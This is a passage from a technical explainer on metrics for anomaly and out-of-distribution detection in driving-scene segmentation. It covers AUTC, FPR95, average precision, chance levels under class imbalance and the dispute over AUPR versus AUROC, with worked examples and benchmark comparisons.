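$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(t)\,dt + \int_0^1 \text{FNR}(t)\,dt\right)$$

Lower is better. A detector that gives every negative 0 and every positive 1 has an FPR of 0, and one that does not separate positives from negatives has an FPR of .5.

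The formula is simpler than it looks. A negative with a score of .30 is a false alarm at every threshold up to .30, so it adds .30 to the first area before averaging. The first integral is therefore the mean score of the negatives, and by the same reasoning the second is one minus the mean score of the positives:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{s}^+ - \bar{s}^-)}{2}$$

In the ten-pixel example, the positives average .75 and the negatives .457, so AUTC is .354. Halving all the scores worsens AUTC to .427, although the order of the pixels stays the same.

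Because AUTC depends only on the two means, it can give a better score to a detector that makes more mistakes. Two of the simulated detectors separate familiar and unfamiliar images perfectly, but their AUTCs are 5.2% and 42.7%. The three detectors with an AUROC of 84.68% have AUTCs between 31.9% and 41.0%, which are lower, and therefore better, than that of the second perfect detector. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a perfect detector with closely spaced scores inspires little confidence outside the benchmark. That concern justifies testing it with a fixed threshold on new data, but hardly supports choosing a detector whose scores already overlap.

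Their experiment with real detectors has a similar result. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its last layer, has a better AUTC than ODIN (26.4% against 33.6%). But ODIN has the higher AUROC, and when both detectors flag 5% of the familiar images, ODIN misses 4.3% of the unfamiliar ones and SNGP misses 14.1%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also observe that moving the threshold changed the results most on the datasets with the worst AUTC. Those datasets had the worst AUROC for each detector too, so AUROC alone would have identified them.

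Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses of AUTC. It weights false alarms and misses equally, so they suggest reporting the two areas separately. It also rewards scores near 0 and 1 even when the correct probability lies in between. It requires scores between 0 and 1, so pytorch-ood rescales them to make the lowest 0 and the highest 1. In segmentation mode, it rescales each image separately, so one pixel with an extreme score can compress the other scores into a narrow range and move that image's AUTC towards 0.5.

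### TPR at 5% FPR and the choice of operating point

ISSU reports the TPR at 5% FPR alongside FPR95. Laskar and colleagues recommend FPR95 for safety-critical uses that need to find all anomalous objects, and TPR at 5% FPR for uses that need few false alarms. The table compares three detectors on the benchmark's video frames, which come from a cheaper camera than the training images. In this comparison, UNO and Pebal were trained with examples of anomalies, and PixOOD was not.

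| Detector | FPR at 95% TPR | TPR at 5% FPR | Open-set IoU at 95% TPR | Open-set IoU at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 89.7% | 84.8% | 9.8% | 55.2% |
| Pebal | 24.7% | 77.1% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| PixOOD | 56.5% | 26.2% | 32.9% | 52.2% |

PixOOD has a better FPR95 than UNO, but at an FPR of 5% it finds less than a third as many anomalous pixels. The last two columns measure how well the predicted and true regions overlap for the familiar classes, counting the detector's false alarms and misses as errors. At the threshold for 95% recall, UNO flags so many ordinary pixels that little of the segmentation remains usable.

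The better operating point for a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use, depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system slows down or asks a person to look, a missed object is probably the greater danger, and FPR95 gives the false alarm rate when the detector avoids most misses. If a false alarm is itself dangerous, for example because it causes sudden braking on a motorway, it makes more sense to fix an acceptable FPR and measure how much the detector finds. Engineers can also set the threshold for a fixed FPR before deployment using ordinary footage, without knowing what the anomalies will look like.

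The standard values of 95% and 5% are conventions, and anyone making a safety case would need to justify the values they use. An FPR of 5% is high for street scenes, since it means about 100,000 falsely flagged pixels in a two-million-pixel image. A recall of 95% can also be too easy a target. On the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Delić and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0.04% for SAFe and 0.1% for several other detectors, so a higher recall might separate them better. The 95% target is still demanding on the ISSU video frames, where SAFe has an FPR95 of 20.4% after training on European streets, and the best of the six earlier detectors in the comparison has 79.5%.

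A detector can reach 95% pixel recall and still miss most of the objects. If a test set contains one overturned lorry that covers 400 by 400 pixels and nineteen obstacles that each cover 20 by 20, the lorry accounts for 95.5% of the anomalous pixels, so a detector can reach the target by finding only the lorry.

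## AUPR: how pure the flagged pixels are

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (TPR). It uses the same confusion matrices as the ROC curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUPR alongside AUROC because they considered AUROC less than ideal when one class is much more common than the other. Other researchers dispute this reason.

### Average precision

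Lowering the threshold past the ten example pixels gives these points.

| Threshold | Newly flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | positive | 1/3 | 1 |
| .90 | negative | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| .80 | positive | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| .70 | negative | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| .60 | negative | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| .50 | positive | 1 | 1/2 |
| .40 to .10 | four negatives | 1 | 3/7, falling to 3/10 |

As the threshold drops, recall never falls, but precision falls with each flagged negative and rises again with the next positive, which gives the curve a sawtooth shape. The curve ends at a precision of 3/10, the prevalence, because at the lowest threshold the detector flags everything.

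Most software summarises the curve as average precision (AP). It multiplies the precision P at each threshold by the gain in recall R since the previous threshold and adds up the results:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Recall increases only when the detector flags another positive, so if all the scores differ, AP is the mean of the precisions at the positives. *Expected Average Precision* (Aslam, Yilmaz and Pavlu, 2004) defines it this way for search results, where the positives are relevant documents. In the example, the precisions at the three positives are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, so AP is .722. AP is also the expected share of flagged pixels that are positives when the threshold is set to the score of a randomly chosen positive pixel.

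False alarms with very high scores lower AP the most, because they stay in the flagged set at every lower threshold. Detector B from the AUROC section ranks a negative first, then two positives, another negative and the last positive, so its AP is .589. Deleting the negative in first place would raise AP to .917, but deleting the one in fourth place would raise it only to .639. Detector A, which has the same AUROC as B but starts with two positives, has an AP of .810.

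### Why straight lines overstate the area

AP treats the precision-recall curve as a series of steps. Some programs instead join the points with straight lines, as is usual for ROC curves. Straight lines are valid on an ROC curve because a system can reach any point on a line by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, between the thresholds at its two ends. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) showed that the same random choice does not produce a straight line on a precision-recall plot.

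In their example, a test set has 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. Threshold A gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and threshold B gives 10 and 30. Between them, each extra true positive costs five extra false positives. With x extra true positives, precision is

$$\frac{TP_A + x}{TP_A + x + FP_A + s\,x}, \qquad s = \frac{FP_B - FP_A}{TP_B - TP_A}$$

where s is the number of false positives added per true positive, here 5. The first extra true positive takes recall from .25 to .30 and precision from .50 to .375. A straight line from A to B would put precision at .45.

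A straight line between two points is too high when precision falls from the first to the second and too low when it rises. Precision usually falls across a wide gap, so the line usually makes the area too large. Davis and Goadrich give an extreme example with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, where the only known point between the ends of the curve has a recall of .02 and a precision of 1. Straight lines give an area of .50, but the correct value is .031. The steps of AP give about .03 because they use the low final precision across the whole gap.

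Points on the precision-recall curve are far apart when many pixels share a score, for example after binning. Sorting the ten pixels into the four bins of width .25 from the AUROC section leaves only two points where recall increases, one with a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 2/3, and the other with a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. AP is then .611, compared with .722 for the original scores. For the same two points, the correct interpolation gives .633, and straight lines starting from a precision of 1 give .750. With many positives and distinct scores, the choice of rule hardly matters.

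### The chance level is the prevalence

If the scores are random, the flagged pixels are a random sample of all pixels, so precision at every threshold is close to the prevalence, and AP is too. A detector that gives every pixel the same score has an AP exactly equal to the prevalence.

For random rankings the match is only approximate, as Bestgen (2015) showed in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, and the gap is large in small collections. For n pixels of which P are positive, the exact expected value is

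$$\frac{1}{n}\left(H_n + \frac{P-1}{n-1}\,(n - H_n)\right), \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

This gives .450 for the ten pixels, well above the prevalence of .300. For a two-million-pixel image with 0.3% anomalies, the two values differ by less than .00001, so prevalence is an accurate chance level for real segmentation data.

AP also depends on prevalence when the scores are informative. Suppose the example contained ten copies of each negative. AUROC would still be .810 and FPR95 3/7, but the positive at .80 would have ten negatives above it and the positive at .50 would have thirty. The three precisions would be 1, 2/12 and 3/33, and AP would fall from .722 to .419, although the detector ranks every pair of pixels as before.

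The size of this effect is predictable. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in terms of r, the ratio of positives to negatives:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{FPR}/r}$$

A detector that finds 80% of anomalous pixels at an FPR of 1% has a precision of 93% if 14% of pixels are anomalous, as in the general anomaly dataset of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Its precision drops to 19% if only 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, as in the same benchmark's obstacle dataset.

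Applying the formula at each level of recall converts a whole curve to a different prevalence. Williams tested this on artificial data, using a classifier's results on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict its curve for a test set with 500 positives. The prediction closely matched the measured curve.

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends stating the class ratio of the test set with every precision-recall curve. It suggests measuring TPR and FPR accurately and calculating the curve for any ratio of interest, and advises against building test sets to match the ratio expected in use. This calculation is useful for anomaly benchmarks because they collect images that contain anomalies, while most frames from an ordinary drive contain none. It assumes that ordinary pixels in the new setting get scores like those in the test set, and it needs a precise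 estimate of FPR. At a prevalence of 0.3% and a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 0.1% gives a precision of 71%, but an FPR of 0.2% gives only 55%.

### In and Out, Success and Error

AUPR depends on which class is treated as positive, so many papers report it twice, once for each class. In OOD detection, AUPR-In treats familiar examples as positive and AUPR-Out treats unfamiliar ones as positive. In misclassification detection, AUPR-Success treats correct predictions as positive and AUPR-Error treats wrong ones as positive. Switching the positive class also means negating each example's score.

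If the seven sound pixels in the example are the positives, the ranking starts with the lowest anomaly score. The first four pixels are all sound, so each has a precision of 1. The other three sound pixels have precisions of 5/6, 6/7 and 7/9, which brings AP to .924. The same detector had an AP of .722 with the suspect pixels as positives. Much of the increase comes from the higher chance level, which is now .764.

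Even a detector that gets everything backwards can have a high AUPR when positives are common. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, calculated the lowest possible area for a prevalence π:

$$\text{AUPR}_{\min} = 1 + \frac{(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}{\pi}$$

For a model that labels 95% of pixels correctly, AUPR-Success cannot be lower than .84, and random scores give .95, so even a result of .96 is barely better than chance. For AUPR-Error on the same model, the minimum is about .03 and random scores give .05.

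Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the chance level next to each AUPR. The table shows their results for the maximum softmax probability on three sets of small images, with chance levels in brackets. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | AUROC | AUPR-Success | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97 (50) | 100 (98) | 48 (1.7) |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 93 (50) | 100 (95) | 43 (5) |
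| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 87 (50) | 96 (79) | 62 (21) |

AUPR-Success is close to 100% on the first two datasets, where chance alone would give at least 95%. AUPR-Error is highest on CIFAR-100, even though AUROC is lowest there. Errors are about twelve times as common on CIFAR-100 as on MNIST, which makes it much easier to flag a set of images that contains many errors.

AUPR-In and AUPR-Out can also move in opposite directions. DeVries and Taylor tested the maximum softmax probability of a network trained on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar scene photographs, AUROC was 93.7%, AUPR-In was 93.4% and AUPR-Out was 92.7%. They then tested the same familiar images against five pooled unfamiliar sets totalling 48,925 images. AUROC fell only slightly, to 92.9%, but AUPR-In fell to 73.3% and AUPR-Out rose to 98.1%. Pooling had lowered the chance level of AUPR-In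 from 50% to 17% and raised that of AUPR-Out from 50% to 83%.

Segmentation results need the same care. *FSNet* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes and tested several ways of finding its errors on both Cityscapes and BDD100k, another dataset of driving scenes. The table gives the results for the maximum softmax probability, averaged over 19 classes.

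| Test images | AUPR-Error | AUPR-Success | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 50.3% | 99.0% | 91.5% | 25.3% |
| BDD100k | 60.4% | 83.7% | 75.0% | 65.1% |

AUPR-Error is ten points higher on BDD100k, but AUROC and FPR95 are both much worse, so the softmax confidence separates errors from correct pixels less well on this dataset. The rise in AUPR-Error more likely reflects a higher chance level, because the network makes more errors on these images. Rahman and colleagues note the extra errors but describe the higher score as better failure detection, and they do not list the chance level.

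When a paper omits the chance level, a detector that does no better than guessing can provide a rough estimate of it. *Average of Pruning* lists an AUPR of 81.8% for GradNorm, whose AUROC in the same test is 50.0%, the level expected from guessing. Roughly four in five test images were therefore probably positives, so the 98.1% that the maximum softmax probability achieved should be compared with a chance level of about 82%.

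### Attempts to remove the dependence on prevalence

Subtracting the chance level or dividing by it makes a single score easier to read, but doesn't make scores comparable across datasets. Rescaling AP so that chance scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1 gives .49 for the ten pixels, which drops to .36 with ten copies of each negative. Dividing AP by its chance level instead raises the result from 1.6 to 4.5.

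Boyd and colleagues propose subtracting the lowest possible area and dividing by 1 minus that area, so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. They note that this reduces but does not eliminate the effect of prevalence. The rescaling makes almost no difference when anomalies are rare, because the lowest possible area is then about half the prevalence, or 0.0015 when 0.3% of pixels are anomalous.

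A more thorough redesign comes from Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. They object to the varying chance level, the curved interpolation and the practice of taking an ordinary average of precisions. The last objection rests on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall). Flagging every pixel gives a precision of π and a recall of 1, and a detector with precision or recall below π has a lower F1 than that. Flach and Kull therefore rescale both quantities so that π becomes 0 and 1 stays 1, using reciprocals to match the harmonic mean:

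$$\text{precision gain} = \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{precision}}, \qquad \text{recall gain} = \frac{\text{recall} - \pi}{(1-\pi)\,\text{recall}}$$

Points on a plot of these gains can validly be joined with straight lines, and the area under the curve, AUPRG, has a fixed relationship to an average F1 on the rescaled axis. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks, and in 24% of the tasks the model with the best AUPR was different from the one with the best AUPRG.

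AUPRG still depends on prevalence. Williams shows that precision gain equals 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't depend on prevalence, but recall gain does. In the ten-pixel example, a recall of 1/3 corresponds to a recall gain of .14. With ten copies of each negative, it corresponds to .91, so recalls from 1/3 to 1 occupy only the last 9% of the axis. The added negatives raise AUPRG from .68 to .97 and lower AP from .722 to .419.

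*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini et al., 2019) found AUPRG "hardly usable" under extreme imbalance because nearly all gains are close to 1. AUPRG is also hard to interpret. Flach and Kull's formulas convert the two areas in the example to average F1 scores of .51 and .14 (harmonic means over a particular spacing of thresholds), so an AUPRG of .97 can go with a very low average F1. AP has a simpler meaning, and the objection to averaging precisions matters mainly to someone who intends to choose a threshold by F1.

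Siblini and colleagues instead calculate the precision that a detector would have at a fixed reference prevalence, π₀:

$$\text{precision}_{\pi_0} = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}$$

They call this "calibration", but it is unrelated to whether confidences are correct as probabilities. With π₀ set to .30, each false positive in the example with copied negatives counts as a tenth of one, and AP returns to .722. On a set of card payments, 0.17% of them fraudulent, the formula closely matched the average over 1,000 runs that randomly removed legitimate payments to reach the reference prevalence.

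The adjusted AUPR depends on the choice of π₀, which can change which detector scores best. Siblini and colleagues compared model rankings on four datasets with fewer than 1% positives. With π₀ at 50%, the ranking by adjusted AUPR was closer to the ranking by AUROC than to the ranking by the original AUPR, so they advise keeping π₀ close to the real prevalence if the metric is to behave like the original. With a high π₀, the adjusted precision also understates the share of flagged pixels that are false alarms. The detector that finds 80% of anomalous pixels at an FPR of 1% has an adjusted precision of 99% when π₀ is 50%, but on a road where 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, 81% of the pixels it flags are false alarms.

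## Why the three metrics disagree when anomalous pixels are rare

FPR is the fraction of ordinary pixels that a detector flags, while precision is the fraction of flagged pixels that are anomalous. In a street image with one small obstacle, ordinary pixels outnumber anomalous ones by several hundred to one, so a detector can have a very low FPR even when most of the pixels it flags are ordinary.

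### False alarms in one image

In a 2048 by 1024 image, 0.12% of the pixels is about 2,517 of 2.1 million, roughly the area of a 50 by 50 pixel object. If those pixels are anomalous, a detector with 95% recall finds about 2,391 of them, and its FPR determines how many normal pixels it wrongly flags.

| FPR at 95% recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 209,464 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 20,946 | 10.2% |
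| 0.1% | 2,095 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 209 | 92% |

At an FPR of 1%, there are about 21,000 false alarms and about 2,400 correct detections, so roughly one flagged pixel in ten is anomalous. Cutting the FPR from 0.1% to 0.01% would barely change the ROC curve, but it raises precision from 53% to 92%.

FPR95 also does not depend on the order of the pixels above the threshold. Suppose detector C ranks 1% of the ordinary pixels above every anomalous pixel. Detector D ranks 94% of the anomalous pixels first, then the same 1% of ordinary pixels, then the remaining anomalous pixels. Both have an FPR95 of 1%, and their AUROCs are close, at .990 for C and .9994 for D. Their APs are .056 and .946, because C raises 20,946 false alarms before it finds any of the object, and D raises the same number only after finding 94% of it.

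### How much each false alarm counts

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both areas in terms of FPR, which shows where they differ. Set the threshold t to the score of each positive in turn, and let q(t) be the share of all evaluated pixels that the detector flags at that threshold. With π as the prevalence and E as the average over the positives, their first theorem is

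$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t \sim s^+}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right]$$

$$\text{AUPR} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim s^+}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{q(t)}\right]$$

The second formula follows from the definition of precision, which is one minus the share of flagged pixels that are false alarms. That share is (1 − π) FPR / q, and AUPR is the average precision over the positives. Both formulas hold in the ten-pixel example.

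| Threshold | FPR | Share flagged, q | FPR / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 0 | 1/10 | 0 |
| .80 | 1/7 | 3/10 | .476 |
| .50 | 3/7 | 6/10 | .714 |
| Mean | .190 | | .397 |

AUROC is 1 − .190 = .810, and AUPR is 1 − .7 × .397 = .722, the same values as before.

Each ordinary pixel that scores higher than a given anomalous pixel lowers that anomalous pixel's term in the AUROC average by 1/N, where N is the number of ordinary pixels in the test. It lowers the corresponding term in AP by one divided by the number of pixels flagged down to that point in the ranking. In the street image, N is about 2.1 million, but the number flagged may be 100 near the top of the ranking and 23,000 at 95% recall. A false alarm therefore weighs about 21,000 times as much in AP as in AUROC near the top, and about 90 times as much at 95% recall.

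The weights that AP and AUROC give a false alarm are much closer when anomalies are common. If half the pixels in an image were anomalous, a detector that found half of them would flag at least a quarter of the image. A false alarm would then weigh at most twice as much in AP as in AUROC.

*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) compared AUROC, AUPR and two single-threshold metrics at the anomaly shares of real datasets and found a similar pattern. The four metrics agreed closely at shares between 10% and 28%, and less closely below 6%. The datasets below 6% included pixel labels for two sets of product photographs, with 0.61% and 3.33% anomalous pixels. Hermary and colleagues calculated each metric for every combination of TPR and true negative rate, so their result describes the formulas and doesn't show how often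 real detectors change rank between metrics.

### Correcting one mistake

McDermott and colleagues also worked out how much AUROC and AUPR rise when a detector corrects a single mistake by swapping a positive with the negative ranked directly above it. The swap puts one more pair in order, so AUROC rises by 1/(PN) wherever the swap happens. By their second theorem, AUPR rises more when the swap happens at a higher score.

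The ten-pixel ranking contains two such mistakes. A negative at .90 ranks above a positive at .80, and a negative at .60 ranks above a positive at .50.

| Ranking | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | .810 | .722 | 3/7 |
| Upper mistake corrected | .857 | .833 | 3/7 |
| Lower mistake corrected | .857 | .756 | 2/7 |

Both corrections improve AUROC by the same amount, so the two corrected detectors tie on that metric. The upper correction improves AP more than three times as much as the lower one, but only the lower correction improves FPR95, so which detector is better depends on which of these two metrics is used.

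For average precision, the theorem is better read as a strong tendency. Moving the i-th positive up from rank r to rank r − 1 raises AP by

$$\frac{1}{P}\cdot\frac{i}{r(r-1)}$$

so a lower rank shrinks the gain but a larger i increases it. Consider a ranking with four negatives at the top, then three positives, one negative and one positive. Correcting the upper mistake adds .0125 to AP, and correcting the lower one adds .0139. Rank usually matters far more in a large image. In the street image, moving the 100th anomalous pixel up from rank 200 adds about 550 times as much as moving the 2,400th up from rank 23,000.

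When a test set mixes groups with different prevalences, the extra weight on high scores makes AUPR favor improvements in the group with more positives. McDermott and colleagues proved a third theorem for two groups, one of which has very few positives and correct predicted probabilities. As that group's prevalence approaches zero, the correction that would raise AUPR the most almost certainly lies within the other group. They also ran simulations with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly choosing the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Choosing by AUPR improved the ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both.

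On four real datasets about people, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when the prevalences differed more. An anomaly benchmark that pools images of large and small objects also combines groups with different prevalences, although the theorem's conditions are unlikely to hold exactly. Choosing a detector by its pooled AUPR could therefore favour performance on the images with many anomalous pixels.

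### Opposite rankings on a LiDAR benchmark

Spotting the Unexpected (STU) is a benchmark of LiDAR scans of roads with unexpected objects on them. The evaluation in *ReinSeg* covers 1,960 scans with 193,879,969 points. Of these points, 87,499 are anomalous, a prevalence of 0.045% or about 45 per scan. The first three columns of results in the table come from the paper, and the last two follow from FPR95 and the point counts.

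| Detector | AP | AUROC | FPR95 | False alarms at 95% recall | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIDO | 27.54% | 95.05% | 34.85% | 67.5 million | 0.12% |
| REL | 10.68% | 97.12% | 11.60% | about 22.5 million | 0.37% |
| ReinSeg | 35.67% | 97.24% | 10.61% | 20.6 million | 0.40% |

LIDO scores points by how well they fit the features of familiar classes, and REL trains on synthetic outliers. LIDO has more than twice REL's AP, but REL has a higher AUROC and a third of LIDO's FPR95. The count for REL is an estimate because its scores come from its own paper, and the calculation assumes they were measured on the same points.

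The hardest 5% of anomalous points explain much of the reversal. LIDO ranks at least 34.85% of normal points above each of them. If it ranked them high enough that only 11.6% of normal points were above them, as at REL's threshold, FPR95 would fall by 23 percentage points and, by the first theorem, AUROC would rise by at least 1.2 percentage points. AP would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points, because precision at that rank would still be below 0.4%. LIDO's advantage in AP must therefore come from the easier anomalous points, which it ranks above nearly all normal ones.

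None of the three detectors is close to usable on its own at 95% recall. Even with ReinSeg, only about one in 250 flagged points is anomalous. The location of the false alarms makes this worse, since 65.5 million of LIDO's 67.5 million are on the road surface, where a car would have to react to them.

*ReinSeg* also contains a reversal between metrics, even though every detector was tested on the same points. Its method adds camera images to LIDO and normally keeps LIDO's network fixed. When that network was trained too, AP rose from 35.67% to 39.98%, the highest in the paper, but AUROC fell from 97.24% to 91.00% and FPR95 rose from 10.61% to 51.81%, or about 100 million false alarms.

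### One detector on two tracks

AP scores for one detector are also hard to compare across datasets, because AP's chance level is the prevalence of anomalous pixels. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, has one track for general anomalies and another for obstacles on the road. The table below shows the scores that Mu, Chen and Xu list in *LARAD* (2026) for Pebal, one of the detectors in the ISSU comparison above. The precision column uses the approximate prevalences.

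| Track | Prevalence | AP | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | about 14% | 49.1% | 40.8% | 27% |
| Obstacle | about 0.3% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 2.2% |

Pebal's AP on the obstacle track is about a tenth of its AP on the anomaly track, yet its FPR95 is less than a third as high. By Williams's formula, the obstacle results would give a precision of 55% at 95% recall if prevalence were 14%, twice the value on the anomaly track.

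Converting AP exactly would require the whole curve, but the two published scores put bounds on the result. FPR on the obstacle track is at most 12.7% at every recall up to 95%, so the converted AP would be at least 34%. It would be at most 74%, the value it would have if precision on the obstacle track were 5.0% at every recall. Pebal's 49.1% on the anomaly track lies between these limits. Prevalence could therefore account for the entire drop in AP, and the track on which Pebal ranks pixels better near the top can't be determined from these scores. The tracks also differ in their objects, scenes and ignored pixels, but the calculation adjusts only for prevalence.

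Low prevalence doesn't prevent a high AP if the detector is good enough. PixOOD's AP rises from 68.9% on the anomaly track to 88.9% on the obstacle track, even though chance level is nearly 50 times lower there. It must rank the obstacle pixels much better, and its FPR95 does fall from 54.3% to 0.3%.

At such low FPRs, small differences in FPR can change precision a lot. On the obstacle track, LARAD, a detector trained partly on ordinary objects in the wrong places, has an FPR95 of 0.07%, and RbA has 0.5%. At a prevalence of 0.3%, those rates give precisions of about 80% and 36% at 95% recall. RbA still has a slightly higher AP, 91.8% against 90.6%, so it must be more precise than LARAD at some lower recalls.

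### AUROC near its ceiling

Current detectors differ little in AUROC. Mu and colleagues report AUROCs for LARAD of 97.28% on the Fishyscapes photographs of small obstacles, 99.14% on the RoadAnomaly road photographs, and 99.82% on Fishyscapes images with pasted objects. The corresponding APs are much further apart, at 77.81%, 94.13% and 97.97%. The RoadAnomaly comparison includes these results for other detectors.

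| Detector | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebal | 87.63% | 45.10% | 44.58% |
| RbA | 97.99% | 85.42% | 6.92% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 97.94% | 90.17% | 7.54% |
| UEM | 98.08% | 92.86% | 8.95% |
| LARAD | 99.14% | 94.13% | 3.96% |

RbA, MultiShiftSeg and UEM are within 0.14 points of each other on AUROC. UEM ranks first of the three on AP and RbA last, but the order is reversed on FPR95. Pebal is the weakest detector in the table and LARAD the strongest on all three metrics, so the rankings differ among detectors of similar quality.

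An AUROC near 100% can still leave many false alarms. By the first theorem, one minus AUROC is the share of ordinary pixels that, on average, outrank an anomalous pixel. In the two-million-pixel street image, an AUROC of 99.14% would mean about 18,000 such pixels, and 99.82% would mean about 3,800, still more than the image's 2,517 anomalous pixels. The problem is clearer at lower AUROCs. On STU, the largest logit of the LiDAR network MinkNet gives an AUROC of 90.92% but an AP of 0.97%.

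Part of the ceiling effect comes only from the scale on which AUROC is reported. On RoadAnomaly, the gap to a perfect AUROC is 12.37 points for Pebal and 0.86 for LARAD, a fourteenfold reduction that would be obvious if papers reported one minus AUROC. Changing the scale wouldn't separate RbA from UEM, however, because they differ mainly in where their mistakes lie.

### The dispute over AUPR and imbalance

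Many researchers prefer AUPR to AUROC when positives are rare. They often cite *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one point on the ROC curve, a classifier finds 500 positives, with 160 false positives in the balanced test and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision drops from 76% to 24%, but the ROC curve is the same in both. Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that the ROC plot fails to show the poor performance on imbalanced data.

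Saito and Rehmsmeier also simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of .8, one with good "early retrieval", meaning many positives among its highest scores, and one with poor early retrieval. AUPR is higher for the good one. The classifiers' score distributions also determine their FPR at any recall. At 50% recall, the good classifier has an FPR of 6% and the poor one 16%, but at 95% recall, the good one has 81% and the poor one 53%. The classifier with poor early retrieval would therefore score better on FPR95.

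One test on real data compared programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. One dataset had 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, .886, but an AUPR of only .054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of .772 and the highest AUPR, .106.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues dispute the conclusion that Saito and Rehmsmeier drew from their simulations. TPR, FPR and prevalence together determine precision, so a reader who knows the prevalence can work out the 76% and the 24% from the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different skill on data with 1%, 10% and 50% positives. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same, as did the order of the classifiers, but AUPR changed drastically, even after simple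 corrections for its chance level.

For users who care about the highest scores, Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUROC up to an FPR of 10%. It distinguishes the two classifiers with equal AUROC and doesn't depend on prevalence. But a 10% limit is too loose for the street image because it allows 209,000 false alarms. A 0.1% limit would allow about 2,100, which is close to the number of anomalous pixels.

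They also examined two methods of predicting which parts of an antibody bind to a target. The methods had AUROCs of .89 and .87 and AUPRs of .74 and .65. Resampling the data to equal numbers of positives and negatives didn't change the AUROCs, so imbalance had not caused the small gap between the two AUROCs.

Adding easy negatives raises AUROC, as the clear-sky pixels did in the AUROC section. When Richardson and colleagues added copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose towards 1 and AUPR stayed the same. In the clear-sky example, AP also stays at .722, while FPR95 falls from 43% to 2.8%. Extra pixels in a street image are often easy background, so AUPR can be the more stable metric when a benchmark evaluates a larger area. AUROC is more stable when the added pixels are as difficult as the original ones.

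McDermott and colleagues object to the general rule for a different reason: the rarity of positives doesn't determine which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where missed positives do serious harm, such as cancer screening. They recommend AUPR where false positives are costly and only the top of the ranking matters, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) similarly warns against confusing class imbalance with how serious errors are. It says AUPR is lower than AUROC because the two metrics measure different things, and rejects the idea that AUROC overestimates performance.

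McDermott and colleagues also traced how the rule spread, using language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers. They found 424 that called AUPR better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. The most frequently cited source was Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper, which argues that precision-recall curves can be more informative under imbalance but doesn't recommend AUPR over AUROC.

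Their case for AUROC as the neutral choice is weaker than their case against the rule. In the street image, AUROC gives a correction at rank 1,500,000 the same weight as one at rank 1,500, although the first affects only a threshold with far too many false alarms to be useful. This gives papers on road anomalies a good reason to report AUPR, but that reason depends on the detector's expected use as well as on how rare the anomalies are.

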